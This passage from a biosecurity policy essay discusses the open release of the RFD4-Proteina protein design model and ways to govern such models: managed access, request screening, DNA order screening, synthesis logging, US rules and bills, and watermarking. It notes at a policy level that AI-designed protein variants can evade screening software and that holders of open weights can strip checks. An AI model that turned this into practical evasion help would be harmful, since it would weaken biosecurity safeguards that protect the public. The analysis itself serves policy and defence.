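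### The October 2026 release

On 21 October 2026 Baker's Institute and the chipmaker NVIDIA released RFD4-Proteina, a protein design model they developed jointly. It determines a protein's sequence and structure at the same time, along with the shapes of the molecules the protein will interact with, and it can use more computing on harder problems. In computer benchmarks it succeeded five to ten times as often as previous models and produced candidates five to ten times faster, according to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026). In laboratory tests, its proteins behaved as intended. In a few days, one doctoral student used it to design an enzyme that breaks down a pesticide many times better than an earlier version that had taken months.

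The terms for using RFD4-Proteina are very permissive. The project page, Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA's *RFD4-Proteina*, links to the code and the weights. The BSD-3 licence lets people use, alter and redistribute the software, even commercially, if they keep the copyright notice and do not imply that its makers endorse their product. Colbert (2026) explains in *RFD4-Proteina Improves Computational Protein Design through Open Science and Collaboration* that Rosetta Commons hosts the model and that a member of its team helped write the tutorials.

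Readers cannot tell from UW Medicine's press release alone whether anyone evaluated the model for misuse. The release reports how well the designs work but does not mention a risk assessment. The developers may have made one privately, or included it in the technical material that accompanies the model. Baker may well have kept commitment 5, which does not require signatories to publish their evaluations.

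The developers did alter the training data for a different reason. Protein designers in Baker's laboratory noticed that the model was producing some overly long helices, and the team traced these to examples in the data. They filtered the data to suit the designers' preferences and kept the main improvements in performance, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *The Communal Brain Behind RFD4-Proteina* (2026). In a way, this is self-governance at its best, because the people who use the tool work near the people who build it and a problem they notice can be fixed in the next version. But the problem in this case was that the proteins might not work, and noticing that a protein might work and be dangerous takes a different kind of expertise.

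Baker's supporters could argue that the release added little risk because earlier open tools could already do much the same things. The performance figures make that harder to assume, but greater success at designing enzymes is not evidence that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

### Between open and closed

Managed access is one option for developers between publishing everything and publishing nothing. NTI's framework for it combines risk levels for tools, tiers of access and ways of verifying that users are legitimate, so a developer could leave harmless tools open to everyone. Managed access would still be a large change from current practice. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's survey are available solely through a programming interface, where the developer keeps the weights and users send in requests.

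Restricting access to a model requires someone to vet its users. Yassif and colleagues point out that OpenAI already runs a trusted-access programme for GPT-Rosalind, and Anthropic runs one for Claude Science. These companies, however, have far more staff and money than a university laboratory. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is also developing a programme, and a shared service like this might suit academics better. Curtis and colleagues accept that access controls may sometimes be warranted for academic models, but they ask that the controls have support from outside the laboratory and still allow other researchers to develop a model further.

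Their request about further development is difficult to meet. If vetted users receive the weights, each holds a copy that could leak. If they can only send requests to a server, they cannot take the model apart or retrain it freely. A scheme could perhaps offer both kinds of access, giving the weights only to a few trusted groups, but those groups would then have an advantage over everyone else. Verification would probably be hardest on scientists at little-known institutions, including some of those Baker had in mind when he spoke of Nairobi. It would also do little to stop an insider who passes every check.

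A developer could instead screen what users ask a tool to design. Yassif and colleagues describe an early version that NTI has built for tools that design proteins to bind other proteins. It flags submitted targets whose disruption might harm human health. Listing known targets in advance is much easier than working out what an entirely new protein will do. The method covers only this one type of design so far, and the list of targets needs more work. Google DeepMind has tried something simpler on its public AlphaFold Server, which blocks a small number of viral proteins.

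For researchers, the main drawback would be false alarms, because a poisoner and someone developing a cancer drug might submit the same target. Vaccine and antitoxin researchers would probably trigger the check more often than most. Some companies would also be reluctant to send a confidential drug target to another organisation's server. Yassif and colleagues suggest using the screen alongside trusted access, which should help, since a warning about a known vaccine laboratory means something different from one about a stranger.

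Of these options, screening requests seems the least damaging to ordinary research, because most users would never notice it. But it works reliably only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove the checks, so neither screening nor managed access can do much about RFdiffusion, ProteinMPNN or RFD4-Proteina, which are already public. If somebody misuses one of those models, the next chance to catch the misuse is when they try to obtain the DNA.

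## Whether checking DNA orders is enough

A protein design is only text until somebody makes the protein, which usually starts with ordering DNA. Checking DNA orders works no matter which model produced the design or whether its developer took precautions, so it still covers designs from open models that people have already downloaded. It also applies to dangers that don't involve AI. In 2017 Canadian researchers rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from mail-order DNA, which alarmed biosecurity experts, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Letter to Prevent AI-Developed Biological Weapons*.

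Only dozens of companies sell custom DNA sequences, so they are easier to monitor than software developers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has taken a position close to Baker's. He prefers to regulate the equipment that makes DNA and not AI research.

Like Baker, his critics want DNA orders screened. Bloomfield and colleagues call compulsory screening "critical and necessary", but don't think it is sufficient. Some of their reasons are about weak rules, which a government could fix, but others are about the limits of what screening can recognise, where a law would help less.

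### Suppliers that do not screen

In August 2024, when Bloomfield and colleagues published their proposal, no country legally required DNA companies to screen orders. Some did so voluntarily, but screening costs money, so firms that skip it can undercut those that screen. The White House has acknowledged that responsible firms face this competition.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Since these are targets, the industry has presumably not reached them yet.

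Even if it did, almost one company in five might not screen. Those companies could sell only a tiny share of the world's DNA, but somebody with bad intentions needs only one supplier. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave such a person unsure which providers might let an order through.

This is an objection to voluntary screening, and Baker now largely shares it, since he has asked Congress to make screening compulsory.

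### Designs that screening may not recognise

Even if every supplier screened orders, the effectiveness of screening would still depend on how well the software recognised threats. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that measures based on lists of known threats "will likely fail to detect AI-generated agents over time". NIST has also said that current tools might miss novel sequences designed by AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Baker and Church made much the same point in 2024.

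Screening software can compare a new version of a known toxin with the original, and better software can recognise more distant resemblances. But a harmful protein with no known relative may match nothing on the list, so the software would have to predict what the protein does. Such predictions are difficult, and a cautious system would probably hold up many harmless orders.

However, the Congressional Research Service points out that an untested design may not work. A person who copies a natural toxin knows that it is toxic, whereas someone with a wholly new design has to test it in a laboratory. For now, this probably makes a new protein less attractive to an attacker than a natural toxin, but the difference will shrink as design tools improve.

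Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, who had both signed the statement, carried out the best-known test of the problem with their colleagues. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, they tested whether screening software would recognise AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins, and found that it missed some. They then worked with the software's makers to improve it, but the improved versions still did not catch everything. Follow-up experiments with harmless proteins suggested that design tools could not yet reliably produce a protein that escaped detection and still worked.

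This is good evidence for self-governance. The signatories had promised to help improve screening, and two of them did so without being legally required to. Specialists in protein design were also well placed to find this gap. A regulator without their knowledge might have kept certifying the older software.

The case is also evidence that screening can fail unnoticed. The companies using the software had no obvious way to know what it was missing, and the fix depended on a well-funded team choosing to look for gaps. At the time, no law required DNA companies to install the improved version. The case supports keeping researchers involved in testing, but not leaving the decision to test entirely to them.

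David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, supports compulsory screening but does not expect it to be enough. He said in June 2026 that because screening may sometimes fail, "we must then have other points of control", and he looked to AI companies to provide them. Geoff Ralston of the Safe AI Fund, which invests in AI safety companies, wants laboratories with biology models to screen their users as well. Both men signed the same open letter as Baker.

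### Did Baker say that screening was enough?

Bloomfield and colleagues also object that people can get DNA without going through a company that screens orders. They are responding to the view that overseeing the step from digital to physical will be enough because a model's output is harmless by itself. They cite Baker and Church's editorial for this view.

The citation is only partly fair. Baker and Church never write that digital designs are harmless, and they propose synthesis logging because "screening sequences alone may not be sufficient". Baker also signed a call for developers to evaluate their software, so his overall approach has never relied only on DNA companies.

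But Bloomfield and colleagues are right that the editorial's controls, screening and logging, both take place when somebody makes DNA. Baker and Church propose no check on a model before release. A more accurate criticism would be that Baker relies on two safeguards at the same checkpoint, so anyone who gets DNA outside it avoids both.

Compulsory evaluation also has gaps. It cannot undo a model's public release, and it does not stop someone from ordering the DNA of a natural pathogen, which screening could easily catch. The two safeguards tend to fail in different circumstances. This seems the best argument for having both, though it does not show that the extra protection would justify the burden on developers.

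### What a record of DNA could add

Baker and Church propose logging DNA synthesis to deal with designs that screening misses. If patients were infected with an unfamiliar agent, a laboratory could sequence it and investigators could ask to search the records for a match. A match would show which machine made the DNA and who ordered it, but it would not prove guilt, because the customer might have passed the material on or had it stolen. If there were no match, the agent might be natural or made outside the system.

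Baker and Church describe screening and logging together as "a practical barrier" to making harmful molecules. Screening can stop an order, but logging only records it, so logging can prevent harm only by deterring people. That might work well on a scientist with a career to lose but badly on someone who expects to die in the attack. Logging would not prevent accidents, though it could help investigators find the source of one.

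*Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report on American biosecurity by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, discusses synthesis screening under prevention but treats attribution (working out who was responsible) as a form of deterrence, in a separate chapter.

Baker and Church hope that logging would also catch threats early, because making a dangerous agent would probably take several attempts. This seems to conflict with their promise that investigators would open the records only in exceptional circumstances. A failed attempt makes nobody ill, so investigators might have no reason to search for it. They would need to check the records routinely or receive a tip. Routine searches might make the system more useful, but they would also make it more intrusive.

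Logging would need nearly complete coverage to work, because a sequence made in a country without the rules would leave no record. Incomplete records would also make it hard to conclude anything from the absence of a match.

Keeping DNA orders confidential would also be difficult. A drug company's orders can reveal what it is developing years before it files a patent. A central repository would hold such secrets for the whole industry, and perhaps some dangerous sequences, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. Encryption would help, but someone would still have to control the keys.

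Opening the records would also require rules. Baker and Church ask for criteria set in advance but do not propose any. They do not say, for example, whether a suspicious cluster of illness would justify opening the records, or whether one government could demand records about another country's citizens. A company might reasonably refuse to take part until it knew the answers.

### How far the law has caught up

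*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American policy on DNA screening from voluntary guidance in 2010 to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made screening a condition of federal funding. President Trump overrode that requirement in 2025 and ordered a replacement, which arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

The new policy requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline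 use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Several experts welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA, with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it would make misuse harder, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting. But Endy doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

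The policy's main gap is that it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may find it simpler to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but a firm with no federally funded customers has little reason to start screening. A future president could also revise the policy without Congress's approval.

Baker and the other signers of the June 2026 open letter had asked Congress for a law that would apply more widely. The version of the letter published by FAI lists Endy, Esvelt, Horvitz and Relman, along with Tom Inglesby and Mark Dybul, who both want more government control than the statement provides. The board chair of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry body that Baker and Church hoped would lead the work, also signed the call for legislation. Church is not on the list, but that doesn't mean he disagrees.

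The signers wanted Congress to act during its current session, but it has not. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January, and it went to the commerce committee. A related House bill followed on 31 August and also went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January, and NTI is already urging the next Congress to combine them. The House passed a different bill, H.R. 3029, in July, but it would have NIST develop voluntary standards, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*.

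The Senate bill would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the research. Auditors would test the companies at random intervals, and officials would review the rules at least every two years. The bill would also direct NIST to develop guidelines for deciding whether a novel sequence is dangerous and to study models that predict a sequence's function. That work could reduce the problem of unfamiliar proteins if the science proves good enough. Suppliers could limit the burden by offering faster reviews to established institutions and skipping customer checks for clearly harmless products.

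| | Baker and Church's 2024 proposal | November 2026 policy | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply? | Ideally all DNA makers, under international standards | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their suppliers | All suppliers selling to US buyers |
| What records? | Every sequence, in protected repositories | Supplier records, kept for at least eight years | No express duty to log every sequence |
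| Benchtop machines? | Screening and logging | Screener must authorise each job, with limited offline exceptions | Makers and resellers must follow screening rules |
| What penalty? | None proposed | Loss of federal funding | Damages of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations |

These measures make much of Baker's screening proposal compulsory, but less of his logging proposal. The November policy comes closer to it than the Senate bill because it requires suppliers to keep records, but a supplier could delete them after eight years, and the policy does not create a shared repository with agreed rules for searching it. The Senate bill does not expressly guarantee the recordkeeping that the open letter asks for.

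Baker's view that design software should be left alone has also prevailed, at least for now. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy places duties on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools. A separate US policy on high-risk research, issued in July 2026, generally does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a hostile country. Neither policy includes the independent evaluation before release that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed.

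The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), where Inglesby and Anita Cicero work, still praised the Senate bill for setting practical standards that many leading companies already follow. But Cotton and Klobuchar's bill itself calls screening a "stopgap" for use while the government develops a wider biosecurity strategy.

Outside the United States, Britain published voluntary guidance for DNA suppliers and their customers in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell in the US. This would bring screening closer to the international coverage that Baker and Church wanted, but it would have less effect on suppliers that sell only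 at home or in countries without similar rules.

### Marking the proteins themselves

A record of DNA orders can show who bought a sequence, but not which software designed it. Some researchers have proposed identifying the software with a watermark in the protein itself, and Raj Panjabi includes watermarks in his plan for biological design systems. A protein can often tolerate several amino acids at the same position, so a design tool could choose among them to leave a faint pattern in the sequence that a detector would later recognise.

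A watermark could lead investigators to the tool that designed a protein, or even to the user if the developer gave each user a different pattern. It could also alert a DNA company that an order was for an AI-designed protein and deserved a closer look. This would help when the protein matches nothing on a list of known threats.

Protein designers have good reason to be wary of watermarks, because a small change in sequence can ruin a protein. A vaccine developer would need to know that the watermark did not weaken the product or provoke an unwanted immune reaction. A detector would also have to avoid flagging natural proteins as designed. Even a reliable watermark would show only where a design came from. Most designed proteins are harmless, so a company that treated every watermark as a warning would mainly delay legitimate research.

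Watermarking is again hardest to rely on with open models, because people who hold the weights can alter how the tool works. Tools already in circulation may also produce no watermark. A DNA company therefore could not treat an unmarked sequence as safe. Watermarks might be more useful to honest customers, who could use them to help a supplier clear a flagged order more quickly.
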